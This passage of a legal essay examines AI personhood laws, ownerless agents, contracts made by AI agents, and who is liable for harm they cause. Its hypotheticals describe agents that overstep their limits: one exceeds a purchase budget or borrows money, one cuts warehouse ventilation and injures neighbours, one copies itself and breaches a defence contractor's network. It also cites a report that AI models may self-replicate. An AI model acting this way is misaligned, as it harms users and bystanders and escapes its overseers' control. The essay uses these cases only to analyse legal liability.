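Thaler lost because of the wording of particular statutes, which legislatures could change. Chesterman thinks legislatures could also make AI systems legal persons but should not do so yet. He calls the practical reasons for granting personhood instrumental and the moral ones inherent.

The instrumental argument for making AI systems legal persons usually starts from companies, which the law treats as persons for convenience. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. Chesterman objects that a company is a group of people whose decisions others can ultimately trace, whereas even the people who built an AI system may not understand its behaviour. Engineers could design a system to act on its own and then disclaim control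 over it. He would instead require developers to keep code traceable, supervise their systems strictly and set money aside for possible harm.

The inherent argument draws on history. Slaves, women and indigenous peoples once lacked full legal personhood and won it through long moral and political struggles, so the present limits on personhood may also be unjust. Chesterman warns that this comparison can trivialise those struggles if AI systems only simulate feeling. He cites the "android fallacy", Neil Richards and William Smart's term for the temptation to credit a machine with moral agency because it behaves socially.

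These two arguments support different rights. A system that had to pay for damage would need to own property and be open to lawsuits. A system that could suffer would need protection from cruelty, which it could have without owning property. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes choosing an AI system's rights and duties one at a time. For example, a court might be able to punish a system that had no right to vote.

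### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars personhood for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves the status of existing companies and municipalities. Liebman recounts that the first draft said only "animals", which would have included human beings. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, returned with a corrected version within a week. Nichols warned colleagues about a planned brothel in Texas whose robots would have had workers' rights, but conceded that nobody was campaigning for nonhuman personhood in Idaho. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, defended the law as a protection for owners, arguing that property rights include the right to own and control technology.

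Utah's law is broader. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, such as weather and astronomical objects. A definition elsewhere in the Utah Code (2024) extends "legal personhood" to the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so a Utah court cannot give an AI system even the limited status of a company.

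The laws in North Dakota and Tennessee are narrower. North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a ban that would also have covered corporations, but legislators turned it into a definition. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" in the state code does not include artificial intelligence, an animal or an inanimate object. Tennessee's law took effect as a public act in April 2026, after votes that the bill tracker FastDemocracy records as 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate had replaced a longer text, which defined life, with a single sentence excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person".

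Idaho's and Utah's laws ban AI personhood. As Liebman points out, North Dakota's definition only governs how the word "person" is read in statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. Tennessee's wording seems to work the same way, so AI Frontiers overstates what these two laws do when it describes all four as bans. None of the four changes much at present, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The main effect, especially in Idaho and Utah, is to stop judges from recognising such rights later.

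By September 2026, AI Frontiers had counted bills of this kind in 12 states since 2022, and these four had become law. Oklahoma's bill came close to being the fifth, passing the House by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. After the bill stalled, he said he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations*, 2026). James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would deny AI personhood and prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

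### Ohio's definition of an owner

Ohio's House Bill 469 had not become law by September either, and it will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. It goes further than the four enacted laws by defining who owns an AI system. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an owner is any legal person that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system.

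By this test, the kitchenware shop, the software firm and the laboratory would all own the shop's ordering agent. The cloud host might too, depending on whether running the computers counts as operating the agent. But the shop could not sell the agent or keep anyone else from using the model. The bill uses "owner" mainly to identify who must supervise an AI system and answer for it, not who holds property rights in it.

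The bill also bars an AI system from owning anything, and assigns whatever it generates to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Three different companies could develop, deploy and operate the ordering agent. If the agent produced a forecast of teapot sales, the companies would still need a contract to decide which of them owned it.

### Objections to declaring AI non-sentient

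The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that legislators can decide who is a legal person, because legal personhood exists only through law, but not whether a system feels anything. It adds that such declarations would do little for some of their aims, such as protecting children from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A child attached to a chatbot is unlikely to care about its legal status.

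In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no provision for scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost would let legislators bar personhood now but make them vote again after ten years, or review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Legislatures can repeal the current laws, so he is wrong that they close the question permanently. But an expiry date would force legislators to decide even if no majority had taken enough interest in the subject to repeal the law.

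Courts may also influence the law. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah, arguing that its legislature had taken away judges' power to develop the law. The case was still pending in 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

Supporters of these laws have a better argument, which is that companies should not be able to avoid responsibility for accidents by blaming their software. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, agrees that AI should not be a legal person but rejects the reasons sponsors gave in Idaho and Utah. The sponsors linked personhood to being genetically human, which cannot explain why both states treat companies as persons. Kalantry instead argues that personhood could leave an injured person suing an AI system with little money while the developer kept its assets. This is an equally good reason to refuse personhood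 whether or not the system is sentient.

### When nobody can find the owner

A rule that makes owners responsible is of little use if nobody can find the owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of an automated newsletter, in which software collects articles from the web and emails them to subscribers. With automatic payments and contracts, the newsletter could run indefinitely without a manager. If the record of its owner disappeared, it would keep earning money, but the government would not know whom to tax.

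An untaxed newsletter could undercut its taxed competitors, so people might disown their software while secretly benefiting from it. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a related problem about agents that create other agents without being told to, and suggests that nobody owns the new agents. Fagan thinks traditional property law can determine who owns them.

Suppose the newsletter makes $20,000 a year after paying its computing costs. If investigators use an old invoice to trace it to the woman who built it, she owns it by accession, the principle that Thaler tried to use in Britain. Fagan generally prefers this rule when software can be traced to its creator. The rule encourages people to invest in software, because they keep what it earns, and it leaves someone accountable for what the software does.

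If the investigators find no trace of her, Fagan's answer depends on where the newsletter runs. If it runs on a server that only one accounting firm uses, the firm gets it, again by accession, because of its connection with the server. If it runs on a large cloud provider's machines, the newsletter goes to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it, under the rule of first possession, which Roman law applied to things that belonged to nobody. A programmer who could get in for $5,000 would have good reason to try, and would then owe tax on the profits.

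Fagan proposes bounties for cases in which taking control of software costs more than the software is worth. For example, nobody would want the newsletter if it had three paying readers left and sent spam to everyone else. If it was worth $500 and still cost $5,000 to capture, a government or charity would have to offer more than $4,500 to make the work worthwhile.

A first-possession rule would make it risky to disown software to avoid tax, since a stranger could then take it. But it would also reward people for breaking into encrypted systems. Several programmers might each spend $5,000 trying to break in, and all but one would get nothing. The winner would also obtain the subscribers' personal details. An intruder might claim that an owner was untraceable when she was only in hospital, so the rule would need something like the public notice and waiting period in many lost-property laws.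 It might be simpler for the cloud provider to suspend the account and for a court to appoint someone to sell the newsletter.

### Arresting the agent or refusing to deal with it

Leibo and colleagues consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, they suggest letting the victim bring a claim against the agent itself. Maritime law already allows this with ships, whose owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody appears to settle the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its core software. As with a ship, this would not require anyone to think that the agent is conscious.

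This approach could compensate a victim without first finding the agent a new owner, but only if the agent had something worth seizing. Unlike a cargo ship, an agent may have copies running elsewhere, and its software may be worth nothing if anyone can download it free. Leibo and colleagues recognise that people would need a stable way to identify each agent, such as an official registration or a cryptographic address.

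They describe their proposal as a form of legal personhood. Utah's law would seem to forbid this, because the law covers obligations as well as rights. A legislature might get much the same result without calling it personhood. For example, American governments already bring forfeiture cases against cash and cars while still treating them as property.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry to keep agents from becoming ownerless. It would link each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Existing technical checks can show that an agent had permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or who has rights in what it produces. Registration would be a condition of taking part in the economy, which would exclude any agent with no identifiable person behind it. Blycha and colleagues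 argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

Under such a scheme, the newsletter's bank and cloud provider could check the registry regularly. They would stop serving the newsletter if its owner died and nobody took over the entry. This would solve the tax problem without rewarding anyone for breaking in, but subscribers who had paid for the year would lose their money unless someone was in charge of refunds.

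The registry would work only where people checked it, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits. They also cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If a copy ran on somebody's home computer, there would be no cloud provider to refuse to run it. Even for ordinary agents, registration would not settle every ownership question. The entry for the shop's ordering agent might name the shop, the software firm and the laboratory, but their contracts would still have to determine what each of them owned.

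## What courts and statutes say about contracts made through AI agents

Courts generally judge agreement by what each side's conduct would mean to a reasonable person on the other side, not by what either side privately intended. For example, a driver who takes a ticket from a car park's machine can treat it as offering a space at the posted price, even if the owner is asleep, because the owner put the machine there. An AI agent that places an order overnight can bind its user in much the same way. The main difference is that the car park's owner chose the price, while the agent's user may have chosen only a price limit.

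Suppose a woman tells a shopping agent to buy her a phone and spend at most $500. The agent has her credit card details and access to her account at an online shop. It orders a $620 phone at the listed price, and the shop ships it. The legal questions are whether she owes the $620 and whether anyone can undo the sale.

### American rules on electronic agents

Two American statutes dealt with automated contracts long before modern AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is now law in every state except New York, which has its own statute on electronic signatures. Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each step, but neither makes the program a legal agent.

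Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Under E-SIGN, courts cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither statute explains attribution in much detail. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which a court can determine from the circumstances. UETA's official comments treat a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipate programs that act autonomously, not just automatically, and leave courts to adapt the rules to them.

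The phone order is therefore very probably the woman's own act. She gave the agent her card and told it to buy a phone, and her private limit was not part of the deal with the shop.

UETA does let individuals undo some mistakes. If someone types 11 instead of 1 when ordering from a shop's automated system, and the system gives no chance to correct the error, that person can avoid the order by reporting it promptly and returning the goods unused. But this right covers errors that an individual makes in dealing with somebody else's program, whereas the woman typed the right figure and her own program failed to apply it. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually requires the buyer to show that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable or that the seller had reason to know of the mistake. A shop that sells a $620 phone for $620 has no reason to know of one.

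Her credit card company probably would not help either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but she handed over her card for this purpose and has received a phone. Her best hope is an ordinary return. Shoppers in the European Union generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, but American buyers usually depend on the shop's returns policy.

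### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no force until a country enacts it, but that December the UN General Assembly recommended that all countries consider enacting it. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the word "decision" for what a system produces because it might imply that the system had a will.

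Article 7 covers who a system's actions are attributed to. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. For example, a shop and its customers might agree that an order over $500 counts as the customer's only after the customer enters a code. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

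A court identifying the user would look at all the circumstances. UNCITRAL lists some that may matter, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not know about each step the system takes. In the phone example, all three point to the woman, so the order is hers. The software firm does not become the buyer just by running the agent. She may still have a claim against the firm for the extra $120, because the Model Law does not affect her contract with the firm.

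Attribution settles only who is behind an action. Whether that person can escape the consequences depends on other law, which may include article 8. UNCITRAL put this article in square brackets to show that it is optional, since some of those involved in the drafting thought existing contract law already dealt with the problem. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

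- the party behind the action could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

The woman might meet the first condition, unless the agent's maker had warned her that it sometimes exceeds budgets. She fails the second because the shop did not know about the $500 limit and had no reason to. If the agent had sent the shop her $500 maximum and the shop's system had then charged $620, she would have a good argument that the shop could not hold her to the order.

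Past dealings matter too. A wholesaler that has sold a kitchenware shop 40 kettles a month for years has some reason to query an order for 400, while an online retailer that has never sold this woman anything has much less information for judging whether her order is unusual.

Article 8 may give consumers limited protection, because it applies only "unless otherwise agreed". A retailer could write into its terms that customers bear the risk of their agents' mistakes, and most customers would accept those terms without reading them, though consumer law might strike out an unfair term. The article also leaves open who has to prove what. The woman may need records of what her agent sent to the shop, and the software firm and the shop probably hold them.

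### Instrument or legal agent

The American statutes and article 7 largely follow the instrument theory, which treats an AI agent as a tool, like the pen in Chesterman's example, so its user is bound by the contracts it makes. Some lawyers would instead borrow rules from agency law, which a court could apply without treating the AI as a person. The court would ask what authority the user had given the system and what the other party could reasonably believe about that authority.

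An example with a human agent shows how these rules work. Suppose a department store tells its buyer to spend no more than $50,000 on coats, and the buyer signs for $62,000. The buyer had no actual authority to spend the larger sum. But if the store has let this buyer order from the same coat maker for years, the coat maker can reasonably assume that the buyer is authorized to place the order. This is called apparent authority, and it means the store must pay. If the coat maker knew about the $50,000 limit, it could not make that assumption, but the store could still choose to accept the coats, which is called ratification.

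In the ordinary version of the phone example, both theories make the woman pay. They differ when the facts change:

| What happens | Instrument theory | Agency theory |
|---|---|---|
| The shop knows nothing of the limit | She owes $620 | She owes $620, because the shop could reasonably assume that the agent had authority |
| The agent tells the shop about the limit, then pays $620 | She owes $620 unless the law of mistake helps her | She can return the phone and recover her money |
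| The agent borrows $620 for the phone from a lender she has never dealt with | She owes the lender | She probably owes the lender nothing, because she did nothing to suggest that the agent could borrow |
| The agent reads a notice about a faulty battery, which she never sees | It is unclear whether anyone on her side knew of the fault | She counts as knowing, because a legal agent's knowledge usually counts as the principal's |

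The last row shows that agency theory doesn't always favour the user. Treating an AI as something like a legal agent limits what it can commit her to, but it can also mean she is treated as knowing whatever the system has read, which may be thousands of pages.

Agency law also relies on the agent being able to pay. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the seller, and one who disobeys instructions may have to compensate the principal. An AI agent has no money, so if the woman does not owe the lender, the lender bears the loss unless it can recover from the software firm or get the money back from the shop.

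A practical reason for making the user responsible is that she chose the agent and could have given it a prepaid card with $500 on it, which is simpler than expecting every shop to investigate every customer's instructions. This reason is much weaker once the shop knows the limit, because it can then easily refuse the order. In that case, Article 8 leads to roughly the same result as agency theory, without requiring a court to decide whether software can have authority.

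For now, American agency law gives little support to the broader theory. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL says that article 7 does not displace agency law, but it means that the person using a system may be acting on someone else's behalf. For example, an employee who orders office phones through an AI agent may bind their employer because the employee is a legal agent, whether or not the AI is one.

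### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Contract rules often depend on what someone knew, which makes them hard to apply when two programs made the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut its system off from outside market prices. Its software then flagged two other customers as having to sell bitcoin to cover their loans, and almost no ordinary offers were left to match with their sell orders.

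When B2C2's program lacked market data, it used a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. That was about 250 times the market rate. The programs made 13 trades at or near that price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The court noted that the program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs, and therefore looked at what its programmer had known and intended. The programmer had set the fallback price in case market data failed, and the court found no intention to exploit other traders' mistakes. The court held, by four judges to one, that the contracts were valid and that Quoine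 had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone looking at a price 250 times too high would have suspected a serious error. Mance's test seems easier to apply to modern AI agents, because the people who trained the model or wrote the shopping software probably never thought about any particular price.

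Suppose the shop had accidentally listed the $620 phone at $6.20 and the agent had bought it while the woman slept. In an earlier Singapore case, buyers ordered more than 1,600 laser printers listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and the courts cancelled the sales because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. Here, neither the woman nor the agent's developers knew about the listing. If the court required a human who knew, she might keep a bargain she could not have kept if she had bought the phone herself, which would give people a reason to use software to hunt for bargains. Mance's test would avoid this by allowing the shop to cancel the sale.

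*Quoine* does not help her with the $620 purchase, because the people who programmed the shop's checkout set it to accept orders at the listed price and knew nothing about her budget. The drafters of the Model Law considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it to use. They left the matter to judges because countries have such different rules about what a party must know or intend.

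### Moffatt v Air Canada and statements by chatbots

A company can also be responsible for what its software tells a customer, even if the statement never becomes a term of a contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, and the airline refused the refund.

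Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument, which it said amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

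The tribunal in *Moffatt* based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare rules. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, so *Moffatt* is better evidence of how a sensible adjudicator approaches the problem than of settled law.

If the phone shop's chatbot had told the woman she would get $120 back after buying the $620 phone, she could use the reasoning in *Moffatt* to claim the $120. Her claim would be harder to make if the chatbot had told only her shopping agent, because she could not say she had personally believed the statement, and a court would have to decide whether a program's reliance on it counted as hers. If the shop made no false statement, she could not recover the money under *Moffatt*.

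### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American case about an AI shopping agent concerns whether the agent may access an online store, not whether its purchases are binding. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

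On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had paused it during the appeal.

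The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August. The federal statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be. They concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

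That conclusion relied heavily on how Comet works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which they had held a company liable because its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook.

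The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. They did not think Amazon had shown much harm either. Part of its evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, which the court found weak and abstract.

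Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the one accessing Amazon, but doesn't establish whether the customer or Perplexity is. The customer asks for a phone, and Perplexity's servers work out each step needed to buy it. In a brief supporting Amazon, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, leaving "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what providers do, and to treat a provider as the legal actor once it crosses a line that is not yet clear.

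### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. It said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. The result under the same statute could also differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the shop directly.

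In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. This moves some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to third parties such as Perplexity. Amazon may not want to sue its own shoppers, but it could more easily show that they had agreed to its terms.

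Contract claims can succeed after hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking statute, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear its case, according to the legal writer Kit Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says that Perplexity's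 own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If new evidence showed that those servers did more than the judges believed, the hacking claims might also become stronger.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it could not see people's passwords or payment methods. Blocking lets Amazon act without waiting for a court, but it only works if Amazon can recognise the agent.

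If the woman in the phone example had sent a Comet-style agent to Amazon, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would make her the person who accessed the site. Whether she owed the $620 is a separate question of contract law. Under the usual rules she probably would owe it, and she might also have broken Amazon's conditions by using the agent. If the agent ran on the software firm's servers instead of her computer, the firm might be the one accessing Amazon under the hacking statute, but the phone would still be her purchase because she sent the agent to buy it.

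## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm, and companies run by AI

AI agents can also hurt people who never agreed to deal with them. Suppose a firm uses an agent to run a refrigerated warehouse, and the agent turns down the ventilation in the machine room to save electricity. Ammonia leaks from a pipe, builds up, drifts into the houses next door and injures several people. The agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the neighbours must seek compensation from the warehouse firm, the software firm that supplied the agent, or the AI laboratory whose model it runs on.

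### Negligence, defective products and employers

The neighbours could accuse the warehouse firm of negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose extra gas sensors would have cost $60,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million leak from 2% to 1%. They would have prevented an average of $100,000 of harm a year, more than they cost, so a firm that went without them would be negligent under this test.

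Negligence is harder to prove when the missing precaution concerns the agent itself. The firm might say that it gave the agent a sensible goal and that the agent turned down the fans on its own. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people share the blame. The law doesn't itself make anyone liable, and defence lawyers will probably put more effort into arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

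Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Makers of defective components are liable too, so the neighbours might be able to sue both the software firm and the laboratory. If a defendant fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

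Under the directive, individuals can claim for injuries, damaged private property and lost private data, but a bakery next to the warehouse could not claim for a week's lost sales. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, and older products stay under the previous directive from 1985.

American law is less settled. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the leading summary of US product liability law applies to tangible goods. Some judges have applied the law more broadly, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed. A US Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki would settle the matter by defining an AI system as a "covered product", but Congress has not passed it.

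The neighbours would have an easier case if a human night manager had carelessly turned down the fans. Under vicarious liability, employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer hired and trained them. This rule does not clearly apply to an AI agent, which is not an employee and cannot legally commit a wrong. A firm that replaces its night manager with software might therefore avoid a liability it used to have. Courts could prevent this by treating the agent's acts as the firm's own, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* did with a chatbot's statements. They would then have to decide what counts as carelessness in a machine, perhaps by asking what a competent night manager would have done.

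### Using the system as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang give an example in which all of these routes could fail. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can say that its product has many lawful uses.

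Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach called Operational Agency, in which courts look for human fault by examining how an AI system works. A court would treat the goals the system pursued as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict results as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a stand-in for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and use it to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. The AI system would remain a thing without rights or duties.

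In the warehouse case, suppose the records show that the software firm scored the agent only on the electricity bill, that the agent had predicted a build-up of gas, and that it could change the ventilation without anyone's approval. The missing approval step is good evidence against the software firm, because somebody chose to leave it out. The prediction is weaker evidence. A capable model can predict many things that no employee has thought about, so its prediction shows little about what employees foresaw unless they saw it or could easily have asked for it. The approach also relies on records, which the defendants usually hold.

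### Which copy did it

Even with full records, investigators may struggle to say which agent acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection. The original and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

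Arbel and colleagues distinguish two identification problems. "Thin" identification links each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because people will often be unable to watch or control what their agents do. A penalty could deter an agent directly by making its goal harder to reach, but only if it falls on the right agent, since fining one copy for what another did would deter neither.

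Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. Like other companies, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate traceable to its human owners. The AI manager could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything. They expect companies that chose badly to run out of money, and the survivors to behave like single agents that respond to fines.

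The certificate would work well for contracts and payments, because a seller can refuse an order that lacks one. It would help less with the intrusion in Arbel and colleagues' story, since breaking into a network does not require a certificate. The incentive might also fail with an agent that expects to finish its task tomorrow and has no further use for the company's money. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss making A-corps compulsory.

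### How Roman masters traded through slaves

Like AI agents, slaves under Roman law could act independently but had no legal personality. They could not own property, but a master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, such as a shop with its stock and cash. The slave could use the fund to do business with other people, though it still belonged to the master.

Suppose a slave ran a pottery shop with a *peculium* worth 1,000 coins and owed a clay merchant 1,500. If the master had ordered him to buy the clay, the master owed the full 1,500. If the slave had bought it on his own initiative, the merchant could recover at most 1,000 from the master, who could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. If the slave owed him 400, only 600 was left for the merchant, though the merchant could claim more if the master had benefited from the deal.

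A different rule applied to wrongs such as theft or damage to property. The master could either pay compensation or hand the slave over to the victim (noxal surrender). The second-century jurist Gaius explained that it would be unfair for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the master more than the slave was worth. A master who had known about the wrong and could have stopped it lost this choice and had to pay in full. Liability also followed the slave, so a buyer could become responsible for damage the slave had done before the sale.

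The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium", a fund to pay a robot's debts. Limited liability companies already work much the same way, and the proposals for companies run by AI would extend the idea to agents. They also borrow the Roman exception for a master who gave the order. Roman slaves often hoped to buy their freedom with the *peculium*, which gave them a reason to look after it. Arbel and colleagues expect a similar incentive in A-corps, where AI managers would look after the company's money because they need it for their own goals.

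Noxal surrender works poorly for software. When a master handed over a slave, he lost a worker and the victim gained one. If the warehouse firm handed over a copy of its agent, it could run another copy, and the neighbours would have a program they did not want. Seizing the agent's core software, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, has the same weakness. The most valuable part, the model weights, also usually belongs to a laboratory that may have done nothing wrong.

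### Electronic persons and the objection to them

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on "electronic persons" would have given the machine its own fund to pay for harm it caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a separate compensation fund, with limited liability for makers, owners and users who contributed to that compensation fund. The European Commission never proposed the new status, and by 2020 the Parliament was recommending that the law treat AI systems as having no legal personality.

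In their 2017 paper, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant objected to electronic persons, arguing that people would use a robot with legal personality to shield themselves from liability, and that the robot might have no money to pay somebody who won a case against it. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which several governments set up to stabilise the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and English courts held that the council owed the money, not the governments that had created it.

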